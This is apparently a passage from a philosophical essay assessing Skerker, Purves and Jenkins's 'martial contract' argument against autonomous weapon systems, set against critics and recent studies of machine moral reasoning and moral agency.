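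The daughter's case has its own weakness, because the wrong falls on a different party. The executive's authority comes from her company, so she mainly lets down the company. In war, the officer's permission comes from the enemy soldier, who is supposed to be the one wronged. In that respect he resembles the accountant's client. Neither analogy shows by itself that handing a task to something incapable wrongs the person who granted the permission. A better example would be a patient who agrees to surgery and wakes to learn that the surgeon let a child operate, though even there much of the outrage is about the danger.

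### Civilians

Skerker and colleagues extend the argument to civilians killed as a side effect of an attack. Civilians also have a duty to support just foreign armies, and they want their own army to protect them, which it can rarely do without endangering civilians on the other side. So they can be modelled as accepting the norm of proportionality. This norm permits soldiers to cause civilian deaths that they foresee but don't intend, when a tactical victory can't be won without those deaths and its impartial good outweighs them.

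On the paper's account, civilians accept this only from duty-bearers who understand the value of life and will make the calculation with "an appropriate reluctance". Skerker and colleagues say that even if a human and an AWS work out the same acceptable number of deaths and then carry out the same attack, the two "would not be performing the same action".

This claim about civilians is harder to accept than the one about soldiers. Civilians were modelled as accepting proportionality because it minimises harms that none of them want. If a machine killed fewer of them than reluctant humans would, the same reasoning seems to favour the machine. The argument also has a gap unrelated to machines. The duty to support just institutions falls only on people capable of bearing duties, so young children have ceded nothing to anyone. If ceding is what keeps a collateral death from wronging the victim,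 even the most scrupulous human soldier wrongs a child whom his attack kills.

### Repairing the older objections

Skerker and colleagues think their argument also supplies what the objections from responsibility, respect and right reasons were missing.

Sparrow had trouble explaining why anyone must answer for a killing in which nothing went wrong. On the new argument, something did go wrong. If nobody can be held accountable for the soldier's death, then he was killed by something that was not a duty-bearer to whom he had ceded his right, so the killing violated that right. The missing responsibility is only a sign of this wrong, and assigning responsibility to someone would not remove it. Even if an officer formally accepted blame for every death his machines caused, the soldiers would still have ceded nothing to the machines.

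One reply to the objection that AWS disrespect their targets is that an accurate weapon is respectful. Skerker and colleagues can answer that accuracy is irrelevant, because "All AWS targets are illegitimate targets." They also suspect that Sparrow misses the force of Nagel's essay. As they read Nagel, an attacker respects a target by attacking him for something the target chose, such as becoming a combatant, rather than for his ethnicity or location. A sophisticated AWS could make that distinction, so the disrespect must come from the broken contract.

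The argument strengthens the objection from right reasons more than any other. That objection no longer depends on the disputed rule that soldiers must act from good motives, or on any estimate of how many do. Young's reply that a machine is preferable because it can't kill out of hatred is also much weaker, since the argument doesn't compare motives.

But the repaired objections are no longer independent of one another. A revisionist who rejects the moral equality of combatants could still have shared Sparrow's original worry about responsibility, but all three repaired objections assume that soldiers have ceded their rights to each other and that machines cannot bear duties.

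### What newer AI systems change

Relying partly on a 2014 book, Skerker and colleagues wrote in 2020 that even the most optimistic AI researchers thought the mental states needed for acting on reasons lay "decades in the future", if they were possible at all. The forecast is now dated, and it did not separate the ability to reason about moral problems from the capacity for experience. Systems that reason in words about moral problems arrived within a few years, but whether any machine has experiences is as disputed as ever. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, see no sign that a scientific or philosophical consensus is coming.

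Models have made substantial progress in moral reasoning. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, used moral dilemmas for which philosophers had written rubrics listing what a good analysis should contain. In earlier tests, models' free-form answers had scored poorly against these rubrics. Zhu and Lazar asked the models to write rubrics themselves. On 100 dilemmas, rubrics from three frontier models captured 84–89% of what the philosophers' rubrics contained, while the same models' free-form answers scored only 68–72%. Four much smaller models did nearly as well at writing rubrics (81–86%) but scored only 54–58% in free-form answers. Even weak models therefore seem able to identify which considerations matter, but organising them into a good answer is harder.

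Another experiment bears on the claim that a machine can't tell moral rules from other kinds. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, gave 14 small open models pairs of phrases that differed in a moral standard or in one of prudence, etiquette, aesthetics or evidence. When asked what a phrase was "a matter of", the models favoured the standard that human annotators had chosen 81–92% of the time. The models can evidently sort the rules, but Liga and colleagues found that the same internal components influenced their verdicts on a theft and on a rude remark. Removing the information about which standard was at stake weakened moral verdicts by only 2–11% in seven of the eight models they tested this way.

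This does not prove that the models miss what is special about morality, because some psychologists think that human moral judgment is also just one use of a general capacity for evaluating conduct. Skerker and colleagues already grant that an AWS could behave like a responsible agent, so better behaviour can't refute their argument. For the same reason, no test of behaviour could show that a machine had become a duty-bearer. Their argument depends entirely on whether moral understanding requires experience.

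Some sceptics would deny that machines meet even the first group of conditions. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that a language model neither owns its outputs as commitments nor produces them for reasons, and that adding randomness to how it selects words doesn't make the selection a choice. Misselhorn (2022), in *Artificial Systems In-Between Humans and Artifacts*, takes a middle position and applies it to autonomous weapons. She allows that machines can be moral agents in a functional sense, able to identify and respond to morally relevant features, but denies that this makes them responsible.

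Semler's *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (2025) is the most direct challenge to the value-of-life argument. She argues that an agent with no experiences could still know that people in pain want the pain to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain affects what people do. That would be enough for it to know its obligations. She points out that people understand why it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, although they can't imagine what its suffering is like. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* makes a similar proposal about remorse. A military robot could have "machine guilt", an internal state that registers an act as wrong, records how serious it was, and changes the robot's future conduct without any pain.

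Semler concedes that the people in her examples are all conscious, and that no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness. Perhaps, then, a being needs some experience of good and bad to begin acquiring moral understanding, which is close to what Skerker and colleagues believe. Semler asks anyone who holds this view to explain how such experience helps, and why merely knowing that pain is bad would not be enough. Skerker and colleagues answer the first question well by describing how people learn to value other lives by valuing their own. They don't answer the second, because their account of how humans acquire moral understanding doesn't show that there is no other way to acquire it.

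Consciousness may not be necessary for bearing duties. Erskine (2024), in *AI and the future of IR*, counts most states as duty-bearers because they can deliberate, reflect on what they have done and act, even though they feel nothing. Present machines still fail her test because they can't independently evaluate and revise the programs that guide them. Skerker and colleagues could reply that a state gets its moral understanding from the people in it, which an AWS can't do.

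Skerker, Purves and Jenkins might do better to rely on their seventh condition, that a duty-bearer has morally significant interests. The martial contract is reciprocal, and a machine that nothing can harm has no protection to give up, however well it understands morality. Semler herself allows that a non-conscious moral agent might have no moral claims on anyone, and argues in *Moral Agents Unlike Us* (2025) that some decisions should go to conscious agents even if the machine is a moral agent. But this reply would change the objection. The soldier would then be complaining that the machine has nothing at stake, whether or not it understands what killing means.

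Even that reply assumes that only beings with feelings can have interests, which Howells-Whitaker and Lazar deny. They start from the philosopher John Rawls's view that a person is anyone with a sense of justice and a conception of the good, and argue that a system without feelings could have both. It would then have ends of its own and be a source of valid claims. They don't think any current system meets this standard or that a future one will meet it by accident, but they think it may soon be possible to design one that does. Such a machine could perhaps join the martial contract, and an army that sent it into battle would then have to consider what it owed the machine.

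## Where the authors and their critics part

Of the critics discussed here, only an anonymous journal referee responded to Skerker, Purves and Jenkins's argument. The others wrote about different arguments over autonomous weapons, or about the rules of war in general, so their points apply to the 2020 argument only indirectly.

### Who does the targeting?

The referee argued to Skerker and colleagues that an officer who launches an autonomous weapon does enemy soldiers no wrong, whether or not the weapon can follow the moral rules of war. If it can't, it isn't an agent, and the officer kills with it as he would with a rifle, so he hasn't handed the killing over to anything. If it can, it must have the capacities of a moral agent, because it couldn't weigh civilian deaths against a military gain without grasping what lives are worth. Enemy soldiers could then cede to it their right not to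 be targeted.

Skerker and colleagues accept the point about simple systems. For capable ones, they rely on their distinction between kinds of mistake, arguing that an AWS could follow the rules without being a moral agent if it made few empirical and practical mistakes. They expect machines to make fewer of these mistakes than soldiers do, because soldiers have to take in masses of data and decide within seconds.

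This shows that a weapon can be reliable without being a moral agent, but not that the officer who uses a reliable weapon is no longer the one doing the targeting, which the argument also needs. Better sensors would make a missile more reliable, and nobody thinks an accurate missile chooses its victims. On this point Skerker and colleagues mostly assert that an AWS has an "intermediate status", meaning that it is enough of an agent that the officer doesn't count as targeting the people it kills, but not enough of one to hold a permission.

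Their best support is the contrast with the submarine's missile officer, who makes the targeting decision himself. He can also understand its weight, partly because he knows that he and his fellow citizens are in principle open to attack too. But the officer who sends out an AWS can understand this just as well, so the difference has to lie in the decision. The missile officer picks a place, while the AWS officer picks an area and a kind of person, and the machine finds the people who fit. The AWS officer may well know more about who will die than the missile officer does.

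Soldiers have long killed people they didn't individually pick out, as in "reconnaissance by fire", where they shoot at places where the enemy may be hiding. The international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller (2023) used this practice as a precedent for AWS in an article attacking critiques that rest on what only humans can do. Schwarz and Renic answered in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2024) that even a soldier who doesn't know whom he is shooting understands what it means to kill a human being. But the officer who deploys an AWS understands this too.

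Schwarz and Renic also describe targeting systems in which a human approves as many as 80 suggested targets an hour, or one every 45 seconds. Since a human approves each target, the martial contract presumably holds. Yet this person may do less to determine who is attacked than an officer who spends a day deciding where, and against whom, to release an autonomous system.

Robillard (2018), in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, argues against Sparrow and the 2015 objection from right reasons. He holds that an AWS is either a genuine agent, with responsibilities and with rights or interests of its own, or a human institution in physical form, with no status in between. If it is an institution, people made its decisions in advance, and its killings are like any other result of many people acting together. Skerker and colleagues reply that soldiers have no reciprocal relationship with weapon designers,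 because if they did, soldiers threatened by an aircraft could permissibly kill a retired engineer who had worked on its design thirty years earlier.

The reply refutes a claim Robillard doesn't need, because designers can share responsibility for a killing without becoming legitimate targets. The rest of the reply supports his position. Skerker and colleagues write that soldiers have their relationship "with the agents who decide to use those weapon systems". The officer who deploys an AWS is such an agent, so if enemy soldiers cede their right to whoever decides to use the weapon, they have ceded it to that officer.

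The concession about simple systems is also hard to reconcile with an earlier passage, where Skerker and colleagues compare AWS to toasters and drills and conclude that no AWS can have permission to kill anyone, simply because it is a machine. From this they infer that officers may not deploy AWS against human targets. But a rifle has no permission either, and doesn't need one. The two passages are consistent only if a machine needs permission when it does the targeting and not otherwise. The claim that all AWS targets are illegitimate then holds only for capable systems. Oddly, a crude AWS that can't recognise surrender escapes this objection, though it faces several others, and improving its software makes the objection apply again.

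Suppose an officer sends a guided missile to the coordinates of an enemy barracks. The missile steers itself, but the officer chose the target. According to the argument, he doesn't wrong the soldiers he kills, because they had ceded to him their right not to be targeted.

Suppose instead that the officer sends a swarm of armed drones to a ridge to attack enemy combatants. The drones find twelve soldiers, pass over two who have their hands up, and kill the other ten. According to the argument, the drones chose the ten, who couldn't have ceded anything to them, so the officer wronged all ten. By the same argument, a platoon under his command could have shot those men without wronging them. A critic will say that the officer decided the fighters on that ridge should die and used the drones to find them.

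If the drones were replaced by a machine that had projects of its own, feared its destruction and saw that the soldiers on the ridge feared theirs, the soldiers could cede their right to that machine, and the officer would simply be giving an order to a subordinate. He would gain little, though. Madock (2024), in *Robot warfare*, argues against Sparrow that deploying a machine with the moral standing of a human soldier would be permissible but pointless, because its army would owe it the same consideration as a human soldier. A machine built for war might also be more like a conscript than a volunteer, and Skerker and colleagues leave out their argument for why conscripts have to accept the contract.

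Neither side has supplied the theory of targeting needed to settle the dispute over the drones. Such a theory would have to specify how much of the choice of victim an officer must make himself, and also give plausible results for landmines and artillery barrages.

### Would soldiers gain by allowing the machines?

On the contractual account, military norms are supposed to balance an army's interests against its enemy's suffering. A machine that never shot a surrendering or wounded soldier would seem to improve that balance, and the army using it could keep more of its own soldiers at home.

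The duty behind the contract seems to support the same conclusion. Soldiers cede their right because the enemy's army couldn't otherwise protect its people. Skerker and colleagues quote earlier work by some of them suggesting that human combatants may one day be too slow to fight effectively. An army without AWS would then be unable to protect its people, so soldiers would apparently have the same duty to accept attack by machines as they have to accept attack by riflemen.

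The authors' account of permissions implies the reply that no benefit, however large, can give a permission to something unable to hold one. This is right about the machine, but a critic can say that the officer holds the permission. Soldiers could cede to enemy officers the right to attack them *by means of* AWS, much as a patient agrees to let a surgeon use a surgical robot. The account does not rule this out, because the officer is a duty-bearer.

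Before the 2020 paper, Simpson and Müller proposed a test based on risk to civilians. Under this test, an army may use AWS only if they make enemy civilians' risk of unjust death lower than it would be with an all-human army, and as low as the technology allows. Simpson and Müller compared this to building a dam above a village. The dam could burst, but the villagers are better off if that danger is smaller than the danger from the floods it prevents.

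This test leaves out enemy soldiers because Simpson and Müller assume that combatants have no complaint when someone kills them. They describe liability to attack as *forfeiting* the right not to be killed, so an officer who sends a machine to kill a liable soldier doesn't violate that right. If the soldier has instead ceded the right to enemy soldiers, he still holds it against everyone else, which more easily explains why a passing civilian may not join in and shoot him. But this shows only that the permission to kill belongs to certain people, not which weapons they may use.

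Simpson and Müller considered whether soldiers might have a special complaint against attack by robots. They expected the horror to fade as robots became familiar, just as shoppers' reluctance to use self-checkout tills had faded, and they could see no reason to object to this that didn't beg the question. If the martial contract is sound, it would provide such a reason, because soldiers who had got used to the machines would still have ceded no right to them.

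Kahn (2022), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*, asks only that a machine act as a responsible combatant would: attack only when militarily necessary, distinguish combatants from civilians, never target civilians, and minimize incidental harm to them. He imagines an officer who has to capture a position in a just war and whose only available soldiers would probably attack civilians. Kahn thinks the officer may send accurate machines instead, and must do so if capturing the position would also prevent atrocities. He thinks this duty holds even when disciplined soldiers are available, provided the machines are better still at sparing civilians. He accepts that using the machines may express contempt for enemy combatants, but thinks protecting civilians matters more.

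Kahn doesn't discuss the martial contract. Skerker and colleagues already grant that a machine could act as a responsible combatant would, but deny that this is enough. They would say that the enemy combatants suffer something worse than contempt, since the officer violates their right not to be killed. But they take no position on whether their objection outweighs the good that AWS might do. So they could agree with Kahn that the officer should send the machines, and add that the officer wrongs the soldiers the machines kill.

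Heller and his critics disagreed over a similar issue. Schwarz and Renic had written that it matters that machines "lack a conception of the value of life". In his 2025 reply, *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller asked why that lack should make war more violent. He calls his own position consequentialist. He argues that a state may use an AWS in a particular kind of fighting only if the state can show that the weapon follows the laws of war at least as well as human soldiers do. He thinks machines may pass this test fairly soon in the air and at sea, but perhaps never in close fighting in cities. He promises to join the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots if the machines can't make war more humane.

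Skerker and colleagues have a better answer to Heller's question than Schwarz and Renic do, although they weren't the critics he was addressing. They argue that soldiers can't cede their right not to be targeted to a machine, because it doesn't understand the value of life. They don't claim that machines would make war more violent. Evidence about error rates could settle much of the dispute between Heller and his critics, but not whether a wrong remains when the machines do better than soldiers. That depends on whether the terms of the contract come from what soldiers have reason to want or from limits on who can be a party to it.

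### When only one side has the machines

The argument from the martial contract applies even if both armies use AWS. Officers on each side would then wrong soldiers on the other, and neither wrong would cancel the other out.

Another kind of objection concerns unequal risk. Paul Kahn wrote in 2002 that combatants may injure each other only while they stand "in a relationship of mutual risk". Under that rule, an army couldn't send machines against human soldiers while its own soldiers stayed safe, but a missile officer couldn't fire from his submarine either. In the martial contract, each side grants the other the same permissions, but the fighting doesn't have to be equally dangerous for both.

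Simpson and Müller defend unequal risk with an example adapted from the philosopher James Lenman. Twenty million people each face a 1 in 500,000 chance of death, so about 40 will die. One policy halves everyone's risk, leaving 20 deaths. A second leaves only 11, but it raises the risk for a million people to 1 in 100,000, five times what it was, which seems unfair to them. A third removes the risk for half the population and halves it for the rest, leaving 10 deaths. The benefits are unequal, but nobody is worse off. Simpson and Müller think accurate AWS resemble this third policy, because the attacker's soldiers face no danger and the enemy's civilians face less than before. The comparison leaves out the enemy's soldiers, who are the people with a complaint if risk must be mutual.

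Brand (2023), in *Why reciprocity prohibits autonomous weapons systems in war*, draws a much stronger conclusion from reciprocity. Following the Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard, he holds that a moral duty must bind people whichever role they occupy. A civilian who demands that a soldier spare her must accept that he could demand the same if they changed places. Brand argues that a human and a machine can never change places, because machines aren't concerned with death as humans are, and no advance in AI will alter that. He therefore supports a categorical ban.

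Brand answers the objection that AWS might save lives by arguing that most unlawful deaths in war result from military strategy, not rogue soldiers, so armies could prevent many of them by changing strategy. He thinks a ban on AWS need not extend to cruise missiles, but he also doesn't think losing cruise missiles would make war deadlier. Skerker and colleagues don't go nearly as far. They accept cruise missiles, allow that a non-human agent could in principle bear duties, and don't call for a ban.

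Brand's argument has a gap that also matters for Skerker, Purves and Jenkins's argument. The officer who sends the machine *can* change places with his victim. If he accepts that the enemy may send machines after him on the same terms, he seems to treat the enemy as an equal, which makes it harder to say that he disrespects the soldiers he attacks.

If using autonomous weapons breaks the martial contract, the other side might wonder whether it is still bound. Skerker and colleagues say that a wounded soldier may rationally resent the officer who deployed the machine, but they don't say that the officer's own soldiers lose their protection.

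Burri (2022), in *If You Care About a Rule, Why Weaken Its Enforcement Dimension?*, doesn't discuss AWS, but examines what follows when a state breaches Benbaji and Statman's contract between states. Suppose two people agree to exchange pears for apples every week. If one delivers pears for two weeks and the other decides to keep his apples, the pear grower may stop delivering. Honest mistakes are different, since anyone might make one and everyone gains from limiting the response. Burri concludes that rules treating both sides' soldiers alike bind as a contract only if the aggressor broke the ban on aggression in good faith. After culpable aggression, the moral rules that held before the contract apply again, and they favour the victim. The victim may still have good reasons for restraint, such as avoiding escalation.

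By this standard, an army's use of AWS would release the other side from the martial contract only if the breach was culpable. An officer whose government had reviewed the weapon and judged it lawful would probably be making an honest mistake at worst. Release also would not make his comrades legitimate targets, because soldiers would regain the right they gave up under the contract if it lapsed. Who may kill whom would then depend on whose cause was just, as revisionists think it always does.

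Skerker could reply that soldiers still cede their right to an enemy rifleman who keeps the rules, even if his army uses AWS. They cede it because of a duty to the people his army protects. Those people haven't broken any agreement, and the rifleman is still protecting them. But Skerker and colleagues also say that soldiers cede the right because they benefit from the arrangement. The more that reason matters, the more an army facing AWS resembles Burri's pear grower.

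### Too much or too little?

Madock imagines a war fought entirely by machines, in a zone without civilians, between states that have agreed to accept the result, as in a duel between champions. Nobody dies, so he thinks the war must be permissible, and that any theory that implies otherwise is mistaken about what is wrong with AWS. He is arguing against Sparrow's objections from responsibility and respect and the 2015 objection from right reasons. At least one of these objections probably doesn't apply to such a war, since Sparrow's demand for respect concerns human enemies and there are none on this battlefield.

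The argument from the martial contract clearly doesn't condemn an autonomous weapon system that has no human targets, such as one that shoots down missiles or drones. An officer who uses such a system doesn't violate anyone's right not to be attacked.

The objection may still cover more than people expect. Simpson and Müller thought that AWS able to recognise tanks and artillery by their heat and shape were feasible within a decade. If such a system chooses its targets in the relevant sense, the officer who uses it wrongs the crew of every tank it destroys, even if there are no civilians for miles. If it is only a tool, he doesn't wrong them, and the objection doesn't apply to some of the most useful AWS.

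Another worry is that the argument proves too little. A machine has no duties to breach, so it is hard to see how it could violate anyone's right not to be attacked. Nobody wrongs a man who is killed by lightning. The philosopher Judith Thomson held that something can violate a right without being a moral agent. McMahan objected that no moral constraint applies to a charging tiger, so it can't violate one.

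Skerker and colleagues don't need to side with Thomson, because they argue that the officer commits the wrong. A keeper who lets a tiger loose in a village violates the villagers' rights, even though the tiger can't. The keeper can also be responsible for a death without choosing the victim, as the officer must be for the argument to work. But unlike the villagers, enemy soldiers have given permission to be killed, so the officer wrongs them only if that permission didn't extend to letting a machine choose which of them to kill.
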